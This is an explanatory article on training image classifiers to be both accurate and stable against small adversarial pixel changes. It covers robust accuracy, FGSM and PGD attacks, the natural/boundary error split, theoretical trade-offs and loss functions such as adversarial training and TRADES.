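# Training neural networks for both accuracy and stability

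## What accuracy and stability measure

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters) that developers set by training on examples. Such a network can label more than nine in ten new pictures correctly and still fail on nearly all of them after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks more than a decade ago, and many researchers have since tried to train networks that are both accurate on ordinary inputs and stable, meaning that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output.

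Accuracy and stability are separate properties. A classifier can have either without the other, and the usual way of training aims only at accuracy.

### Training a classifier

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so the network's input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The label y is one of the ten classes. The network computes ten scores from x and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Its answer is the class with the highest probability.

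To train the network, a developer needs a number for how badly it is doing. The number of mistakes is the obvious choice, but it changes in jumps: a slight adjustment of one parameter usually leaves the count where it was, so the count gives no hint which way to adjust. Minimising it is also NP-hard in general, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time. Developers use a smooth substitute instead, most often the cross-entropy loss:

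L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, and p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Gradient descent then lowers the average loss. The gradient ∇L with respect to θ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of pictures and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction, repeating this batch by batch over many passes through the training set. After training, the developer freezes the parameters and runs the network on the test pictures, which it has not trained on. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy.

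### Stability without correctness

A classifier is stable at a picture x if it gives the same label to every picture sufficiently close to x. The true label does not enter into this. (In machine learning "stability" also names insensitivity to changes in the training data and the smooth convergence of training, and neither sense applies here.)

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, quantify the idea with the robustness radius, the distance from x to the nearest input that receives a different label. They observe that only a constant classifier could have some minimum radius at every possible input. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs right beside the boundary have a radius close to zero. They therefore consider only inputs that actually occur, and define a classifier's stability as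 the share of these inputs whose radius is at least a chosen value.

Even on this definition, the constant classifier gets a perfect score. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* gives the extreme example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which is perfectly robust but unreliable. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, it would be right 10% of the time. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result in practice. Small networks trained on pictures altered by a strong attack ended up predicting one fixed class for everything, although the same networks could become accurate under ordinary training. They had too little capacity to be both accurate and stable, and training on the altered pictures made them stable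 but not accurate.

A useful measure is therefore the share of inputs on which the classifier is correct and stays correct. Wang and colleagues call this share "astuteness". *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the same word and treats it as another name for robust accuracy, the more common term. A classifier g is robustly correct on a picture x with true label y if g(x′) = y for every x′ that an attacker may put in place of x. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which g is robustly correct. Papers often use "robustness" for both stability and robust accuracy. The constant classifier is a quick way to check which one an author means, because it scores 100% on stability and 10% on robust accuracy.

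### How small a "small change" is

The definition needs a rule for which pictures x′ the attacker may use. The standard rule takes the change δ = x′ − x, a list of 3,072 differences, and limits its size. Two measures of size, or norms, dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of the absolute values |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single colour value, whereas the l-2 norm combines the changes to all of them. If an attacker shifts each of the 3,072 values by 0.031, the l-infinity norm of the change is 0.031 and the l-2 norm is about 1.7. If the attacker instead takes one value from black to full brightness, both norms equal 1. The faint change across the whole picture is therefore much smaller than the single-value change under the l-infinity norm, but larger under the l-2 norm.

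The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each colour value may move by up to eight steps in either direction. The definition makes sense only if the budget is small. Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform grey that no classifier could label correctly. A norm also only approximates what people notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its content plain to any viewer, but the l-infinity budget excludes it because it can change many pixels by much more than 8/255.

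### Finding the worst change

Robust accuracy covers every allowed change to a picture, which is too many to test. If each colour value can move up to eight steps up or down, it has up to 17 allowed settings. A picture with 3,072 colour values therefore has up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Attackers and testers use the gradient to search among them. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters and lower the loss on fixed pictures, whereas an attack uses it to adjust the picture and raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed.

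The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. The sign function reduces each of these slopes to plus or minus one, so every colour value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is roughly linear over this distance, it rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This explains why adversarial changes are more damaging than random noise of the same size. If all 3,072 slopes are equally steep, the effects of the attacker's 3,072 changes add up. Random changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical effect equal to that of √3,072, or about 55, changes, so the attack is about 55 times as strong as the noise.

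Real networks curve, and one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The number α is the step size, and Π stands for projection. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, projection moves it back to the nearest allowed picture. Under the l-infinity norm, this means clipping each colour value separately. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, steps of size 2 and a random starting point inside the budget. For example, suppose a colour value was 100 in the original and starts at 103, with a slope that stays positive. It goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and it stays at 108 after that. Without the projection, seven steps could move it 14 away from its starting value.

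Measured robust accuracy depends a good deal on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training) and found it 87.3% accurate on clean test pictures, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Any such measurement is an upper bound, since a stronger, untried attack may fool the network on more pictures. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD comes close to the true value. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single picture, the losses it reached were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and this has held up fairly well for their own model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, lists a model from their paper at 44.04%.

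### Why ordinary training leaves stability open

Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) over the 50,000 training pictures. Each term depends only on the network's output for one picture, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training pictures have the same loss, however differently they behave a few brightness steps away. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that make no mistakes on the same training data. One has a boundary that passes close to many of the points, while the other's boundary stays farther away, and only the second classifier resists small changes. Clean test accuracy cannot reliably tell them apart either, because it adds 10,000 more points but still leaves out their surroundings.

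The loss used in ordinary training also permits stable networks, but in practice gradient descent does not tend to find them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used image network 28 layers deep, had 94.78% clean accuracy after standard training on CIFAR-10 but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. For every test picture that the network classified correctly, the attacks found an allowed change that made it wrong. Robust accuracy measured this way is usually only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it, but this figure is exact because it is already zero.

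### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues connect clean and robust accuracy by an identity that much later work relies on. They state it for two classes, but the argument works for any number. For a given budget, each test picture belongs to exactly one of these groups:

- the classifier gets the unaltered picture wrong;
- the classifier gets it right, but some change within the budget makes it wrong;
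- the classifier gets it right, and no change within the budget makes it wrong.

The share of pictures in the first group is the natural error, which is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The share in the second is the boundary error, so named because these pictures lie within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. Robust error, 100% minus the robust accuracy, is the share on which an attacker can get a wrong answer. That covers the second group by definition. It covers the first as well, because leaving the picture alone is also an allowed change, of size zero. The groups do not overlap, so their shares add:

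robust error = natural error + boundary error

A model's robust accuracy therefore can never exceed its clean accuracy, and the difference between them is the boundary error. When the perturbation budget is zero, the boundary error is zero and the two accuracies are equal.

One of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 with a filtering step, MeanSparse, added after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 93.60% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. Its natural error is therefore 6.40 points, its boundary error is 93.60 − 75.28 = 18.32 points, and its robust error is 24.72 points. RobustBench also records a stronger attack that works around the filtering step and lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%. The natural error does not change because it involves no attack, so the boundary error rises by the full 2.18 points.

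The table compares this model with other classifiers, all on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. The last three columns are calculated from the two accuracies, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for every picture | 10.00 | 10.00 | 90.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 5.22 | 94.78 | 100.00 |
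| Five-layer network with provable robustness (2020) | 44.73 | 32.64 | 55.27 | 12.09 | 67.36 |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, AutoAttack | 93.60 | 75.28 | 6.40 | 18.32 | 24.72 |
| The same model, stronger attack | 93.60 | 73.10 | 6.40 | 20.50 | 26.90 |

The classifier that always outputs "dog" has a robust accuracy of 10%, while the standard network has 0%, so the constant classifier is better by that measure alone. The five-layer network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered pictures, which leaves fewer correct answers for an attack to change. Its boundary error is therefore smaller than the MeanSparse model's, even though it is a much worse classifier. A low boundary error means little without the natural error. The MeanSparse model's boundary error is about three times its natural error, so most of its errors under attack are on pictures that it classifies correctly when they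 are unaltered.

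## Deciding whether the two goals can coexist

A boundary error of 18 points can arise either because training missed a classifier that would have been both accurate and stable, or because no such classifier exists for the given data and budget. In the second case, changing the loss function, enlarging the network or training longer won't help, so it makes sense to look at the data before designing the training.

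Researchers have proved that accuracy and stability conflict on some data and are compatible on other data. These proofs are consistent because they start from different assumptions. Researchers disagree about which assumptions hold for real images.

### A task in which the goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features:

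x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = ηy + noise, for each of the other d features

The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent across features. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. The weak feature predicts so poorly because its noise is more than thirty times as large as its signal.

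Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A developer who cares only about clean accuracy should use the average and largely ignore x₁.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time, even though the change to each weak feature is tiny compared with the noise already in it. A classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into a negative number.

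One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features gets the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none does. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against a budget of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

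The proof uses an attack that makes the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input, and vice versa. Of 1,000 clean inputs, about 50 have a wrong strong feature, which points to one label while the weak features point to the other. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature on at most 10 of these 50, or one in five. After the attack, the strong and weak features disagree on the other 950 inputs, where the strong feature is right. These inputs look the same to the classifier as the clean ones on which the features disagreed, so it still follows the strong feature at most one time in five and classifies at most 190 of them correctly. On the remaining 50 attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong label. The classifier could be right there only by predicting the opposite of what all the features indicate, but they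 are correct on 950 of the clean inputs, so using its 10 mistakes this way would gain far fewer correct answers.

This argument holds for any training method and any amount of data. It applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of how the inputs arise, so the conflict comes from the data distribution and the budget. The argument requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the budget is at least 2η, the distance between the two classes' average values on a weak feature.

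Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which classifier training would find. They considered a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with p up to 0.975 and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). Minimising its ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising its loss on attacked inputs puts all the weight on x₁, making both accuracies equal p.

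Their experiments on real images partly match the model. They trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. On CIFAR-10, their network had 92.20% clean accuracy after ordinary training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% after adversarial training at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. But on MNIST, adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 left clean accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.36% compared with 99.31% after ordinary training. When they used only a small part of the MNIST training set, adversarial training raised clean accuracy. This benefit faded and then reversed as they added examples, which is some evidence that a shortage of data is not the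 only cause of the lost accuracy.

The model predicts a loss of clean accuracy among trained networks, but poor training could also cause one. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives simple examples in which the choice of model creates the trade-off. If a model changes its answer on more than half of the perturbed inputs, raising its clean accuracy lowers its accuracy on perturbed inputs. This is easiest to see with two classes, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right and changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so a model that changes most of its answers does better under perturbation if more of them were wrong to begin with.

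### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

The task above matters for practice only if real pictures contain something like its weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each picture:

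average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

To test whether such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class as the target, say "cat". They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinarily trained network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test pictures.

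When they chose the targets at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they chose each target by a fixed rule based on the original class, for example labeling every dog picture "cat". A network that learned only what people can see would then call dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the trained network reached 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs and groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

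The second result is more convincing. In a published reply, Gabriel Goh found that with random targets, a little of the visible content leaks into the new labels and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, any such leak would push the network towards wrong answers, so it cannot explain the 43.7%.

In a complementary experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each training picture x, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same values in its last internal layer as it did for x. They gave the new picture the label of x, and it should contain little beyond the features that a robust network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had good clean accuracy and fair robust accuracy on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure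 with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one, clean accuracy was again good but robust accuracy was almost zero.

These experiments explain why ordinary training produces unstable networks. The loss rewards any feature that predicts the label, and some predictive features are fragile. The experiments do not explain every adversarial example. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use these fragile features. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes a related argument about conditions that change without an attacker. It argues that training for accuracy in one environment rewards every correlation that holds there, including those that fail elsewhere.

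Accuracy and stability conflict only if the fragile features carry information that the robust features lack. If the robust features were enough to classify every picture, a network could ignore the fragile ones without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a case, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust. People recognise objects in photographs well and are not disturbed by small changes to pixels, which may suggest that the two goals can coexist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, and that they may do so precisely by using fragile features to which people do not respond.

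### The case for compatibility

If two pictures with different labels are more than 2ε apart, no picture lies within ε of both, so a classifier can be correct throughout both neighbourhoods. Yang and colleagues therefore searched four image sets for the closest pairs with different labels, measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. One set, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

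| Image set | Budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training picture | Training-set distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps in some colour value, while the attacker may change each value by at most eight. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

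They then proved that this separation is sufficient. Suppose that any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. Each possible input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so it stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other. The classifier's answer therefore doesn't change, so it is perfectly accurate and perfectly stable up to r. Its outputs, which are these distances divided by r, also vary gently near the data. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, meaning that it changes by at most 1/r times the change in the input.

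On this view, Tsipras and colleagues' task is a poor model of photographs. Its classes overlap, because the noise has no upper limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Their theorem also requires a budget as large as the distance between the class averages, whereas the usual budgets for image sets are less than half the distance between the closest pictures of different classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seen in practice comes from current training methods.

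### What the distances leave open

The proof covers all possible members of each class, but the measurements cover only the collected pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any close pairs that exist must be too rare to appear in the test set, so they still expect both goals to be achievable there.

One of their own control measurements suggests that this gives too much weight to the distances. To show that real classes are better separated than random groups, they assigned random labels to the pictures and searched again for the closest pair with different labels. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance in the training set did drop, from 0.212 to 0.125. But 0.125 is still about twice 2ε, so randomly labelled CIFAR-10 also passes the test, even though no classifier could predict random labels for new pictures. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, and almost any two different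 photographs differ a lot in at least one of them.

The task with one strong and 10,000 weak features is a stronger example of the same point. The difference between two examples on any one weak feature has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With 10,000 such features, even the closest pair with different labels among 50,000 random examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 on some feature, over sixty times the budget of 0.06. The samples make this task look far better separated than CIFAR-10, but no classifier for it can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. The limit comes from inputs outside the sample. Subtracting 0.06 from every weak feature of a +1 example gives weak features that are entirely typical of a −1 example.

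Unlike in this artificial task, people can look at an altered photograph and judge whether it still shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran this test on MNIST. Their procedure takes a digit, finds the most similar training picture of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changes the original towards it as far as the budget allows. They showed each result to several people and counted a success if more than 70% agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, people relabelled 21% of the digits altered this way and 26% of those the researchers altered by hand. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. People relabelled none of the unaltered pictures.

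Human labellers judged that many digits altered within a budget of 0.3 had become different digits, so a classifier that is perfectly stable at 0.3 would be wrong on them. If the distances between MNIST training pictures described all possible digits, such a classifier would be correct everywhere, because the closest two pictures with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget. Tramèr and colleagues found these errors in a network for which another team had proved 87% accuracy against every change up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the pictures altered by the automatic procedure and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it counted the original label as correct even after the digit had changed.

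This does not refute Yang and colleagues at the perturbation budget of 0.1 that they used for MNIST. But the distances cannot show that images keep their true labels at that budget, or at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Showing that requires looking at the perturbed images.

### From existence to learning

Even if a suitable classifier exists, training may fail to find it. Yang and colleagues trained a network of ordinary design on CIFAR-10, including the test images, and it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those test images. The network therefore has enough capacity to classify these images both accurately and robustly, but the experiment doesn't measure how it would perform on images it hadn't seen in training.

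Without that help, the results were much worse. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-40-10 and a ten-step PGD attack. The TRADES training loss is the clean loss plus a penalty, here with a weight of 6, on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked inputs. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which usually helps the network do well on new inputs. The third column is calculated from the reported figures.

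| Training | Clean accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training set | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.69 | 78.81 | 52.32 |

The adversarially trained network was correct and stable on 93% of its training pictures, but on fewer than half of the new ones. It could therefore meet both goals at once on pictures it had trained on, but the rule it learned did not carry over reliably to others.

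Yang and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the methods, and the results with dropout partly support their view. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so at least part of the loss in accuracy was avoidable. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

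The large gap between performance on training and test pictures is not enough to decide between the two explanations. A flexible enough network could also memorise 50,000 examples of the task with 10,000 weak features, because the examples lie so far apart. It would then fail on new examples because no classifier could do better on that task. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues have also shown that, for some constructed tasks, a robust classifier exists but is far harder to compute than an accurate one.

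### A fault in the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the conflict to the loss that adversarial training minimises. Labels are often uncertain. Suppose 95% of people would read a handwritten digit as a 4 and the rest as a 9, but only 70% would read it as a 4 after a small change to the loop. An ideal model would give a 4 a probability of 95% for the first picture and 70% for the second, but adversarial training pushes the model towards 95% for both.

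Write p(x) for the true label probabilities at x and q(x) for the model's. The usual robust error and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), are

usual error = average over x of max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) )

SCORE = average over x of max over x′ of KL( p(x′) ‖ q(x′) )

where x′ ranges over all pictures within the budget. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are equal. The two formulas differ in a single symbol. Under the usual error, a model that gives the true probabilities everywhere does not get the best possible score unless those probabilities are constant within the budget, so training pulls it away from the most accurate answer towards one that is too smooth. Under SCORE, the true probabilities are optimal by construction.

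Nobody can compute SCORE on real pictures, because the true probabilities at x′ are unknown. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing KL with a proper distance between probabilities, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It then follows that

|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. C does not depend on the model. The right-hand inequality means that lowering the usual error also pushes down a ceiling on SCORE. The left-hand one means that lowering the usual error below C makes SCORE rise again, because the model has become smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, they saw the turn at the predicted place. They suggest that this helps to explain why adversarially trained networks often get worse on new pictures late in training.

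Plain distances trained poorly in their experiments, so they used a squared distance, the squared error between the two lists of probabilities. This requires only a small change to existing code. For TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18, using squared error raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. For plain adversarial training, it left clean accuracy about the same (82.46% before, 82.13% after) and raised robust accuracy by one point.

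With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and a million generated images, they reached 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for an earlier model with the same design and amount of generated data. Part of this gain came from putting less weight on the stability term. Lowering the weight from 6 to 4 raised their average clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.89%.

The remedy is useful, but it removes only one source of conflict. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, even if its probability changes. That assumption fails in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attack typically turns an input that almost certainly has one label into one that almost certainly has the other. No redefinition of the loss recovers the original label. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off remains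 in practice when training data are limited.

### Checks on a new data set

Measuring class separation takes little compute. It requires finding each example's nearest neighbor with a different label, using the same norm as the perturbation budget ε, first within the training set and then from the test set to the training set. If two such examples are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within the budget of both. A classifier can give only one label at that point, so it can be robustly correct on at most one of the two examples. Counting such pairs, with no example used twice, gives a lower bound on the number of robust errors in that sample.

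The closest pairs are worth inspecting before drawing conclusions, because many will be mistakes in the data. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues found one picture that appeared twice, labeled once as 1 and once as 5. Restricted ImageNet contained three pictures that each appeared both as a cat and as a dog. If close pairs remain after cleaning, the budget is too large for the data or the classes overlap. If none remain, this is weak evidence that the two goals can coexist, and repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how weak. If the shuffled labels also produce no close pairs, as on CIFAR-10, the distances can't be used to distinguish learnable classes from random ones.

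Human labelling tests the more important assumption, that inputs within the budget keep their labels. The sample should include changes designed to alter the content, like those of Tramèr and colleagues, as well as attacks that aim to change a network's answer and may leave the content alone. Several people should say what each picture shows without seeing the original, with unaltered pictures mixed in to measure ordinary disagreement. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people instead chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the adversarial images, they matched the computer's answer more often than chance, but this measures how well people can predict a machine.

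If people confidently give many of the altered pictures a new label, the budget for alterations is too large, and training for stability at that budget would teach the network wrong answers. If they keep the original labels, their accuracy on the altered pictures is achievable, and a network that falls well short of it has room to improve. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes a human evaluation of this sort. How much a low rate of relabelling reassures us depends on how thorough the search for alterations was, since careful changes by hand can succeed where an automatic procedure fails.

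## Writing both goals into the training loss

Once a developer has chosen a budget for changes small enough that pictures keep their labels, training has to keep the network's answer the same for every change within that budget. The ordinary loss does not penalize answers that change, and researchers have been modifying it since 2014. They choose nearby inputs in different ways, and they compare the network's output on those inputs with either the true label or its output on the unaltered picture.

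### Averaging the clean and the attacked loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained on a weighted average of two ordinary losses:

mixed loss = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)

Here x′ is the picture after a one-step FGSM attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5, their first guess, and did not try other values. Each training step applies FGSM to the current batch using the current parameters, computes both losses and adjusts the parameters to lower their average. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on mixtures of this kind, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient.

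At the time, the mixed loss seemed to improve accuracy as well as stability. On MNIST, it lowered a network's error on clean test pictures from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version of the network overfitted under ordinary training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with the mixed loss. Its error on pictures attacked by FGSM at a budget of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on pictures with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of the attacked pictures wrong.

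The gain in accuracy did not carry over to harder images. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a clean term and an attacked term in the loss, and its clean accuracy was 85.25%, about ten points lower than the same design after ordinary training. The one-step attack, FGSM, was also too weak for training. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained only on FGSM images learned to handle the narrow set of changes FGSM produces. They did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD.

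### Comparing the network's outputs with each other

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted networks to cope with everyday image processing, such as compression and resizing. In one of their examples, a network gave the class "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although a viewer could not tell the frames apart. Their loss was

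stability training loss = L(θ, x, y) + α · D( p(x), p(x′) )

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, D measures how much two such lists differ, and x′ is a copy of the picture with random Gaussian noise. The label y appears only in the first term, so the network learns the right answer from the clean picture. The second term only keeps its output on the noisy copy close to its output on the original.

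They did not use the label for the noisy copies because ordinary training on noisy images had made the network worse on clean ones. They had tried it on a network that ranks images by similarity, whose score is the number of test comparisons it ranks correctly minus the number it gets wrong. Adding noisy images to the training set lowered the score on clean images from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with twice as much noise. Stability training raised it slightly, from 7,312 to 7,368.

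They also tested classification on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Stability training did not reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 77.9% with it and 77.8% without it. On images heavily compressed as JPEGs, at quality level 10, accuracy was 67.9% with stability training and 61.1% without it. Later researchers tested the method on other distortions.

Training with random noise, however, gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and measured 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Random noise is far weaker than an attack of the same size, so a network can be stable under noise while every input still has directions in which an attack would succeed. To make a network resist attacks, training has to search for x′ rather than draw it at random.

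### Training on the worst case alone

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term altogether. Their objective, the basis of what is now called adversarial training, is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where δ ranges over all changes within the budget. Each training step has two parts. PGD first searches for the worst δ. The program then replaces each picture with its attacked version and adjusts the parameters as in ordinary training. One attack per picture is enough, because PGD starts from a new random point the next time the picture comes up.

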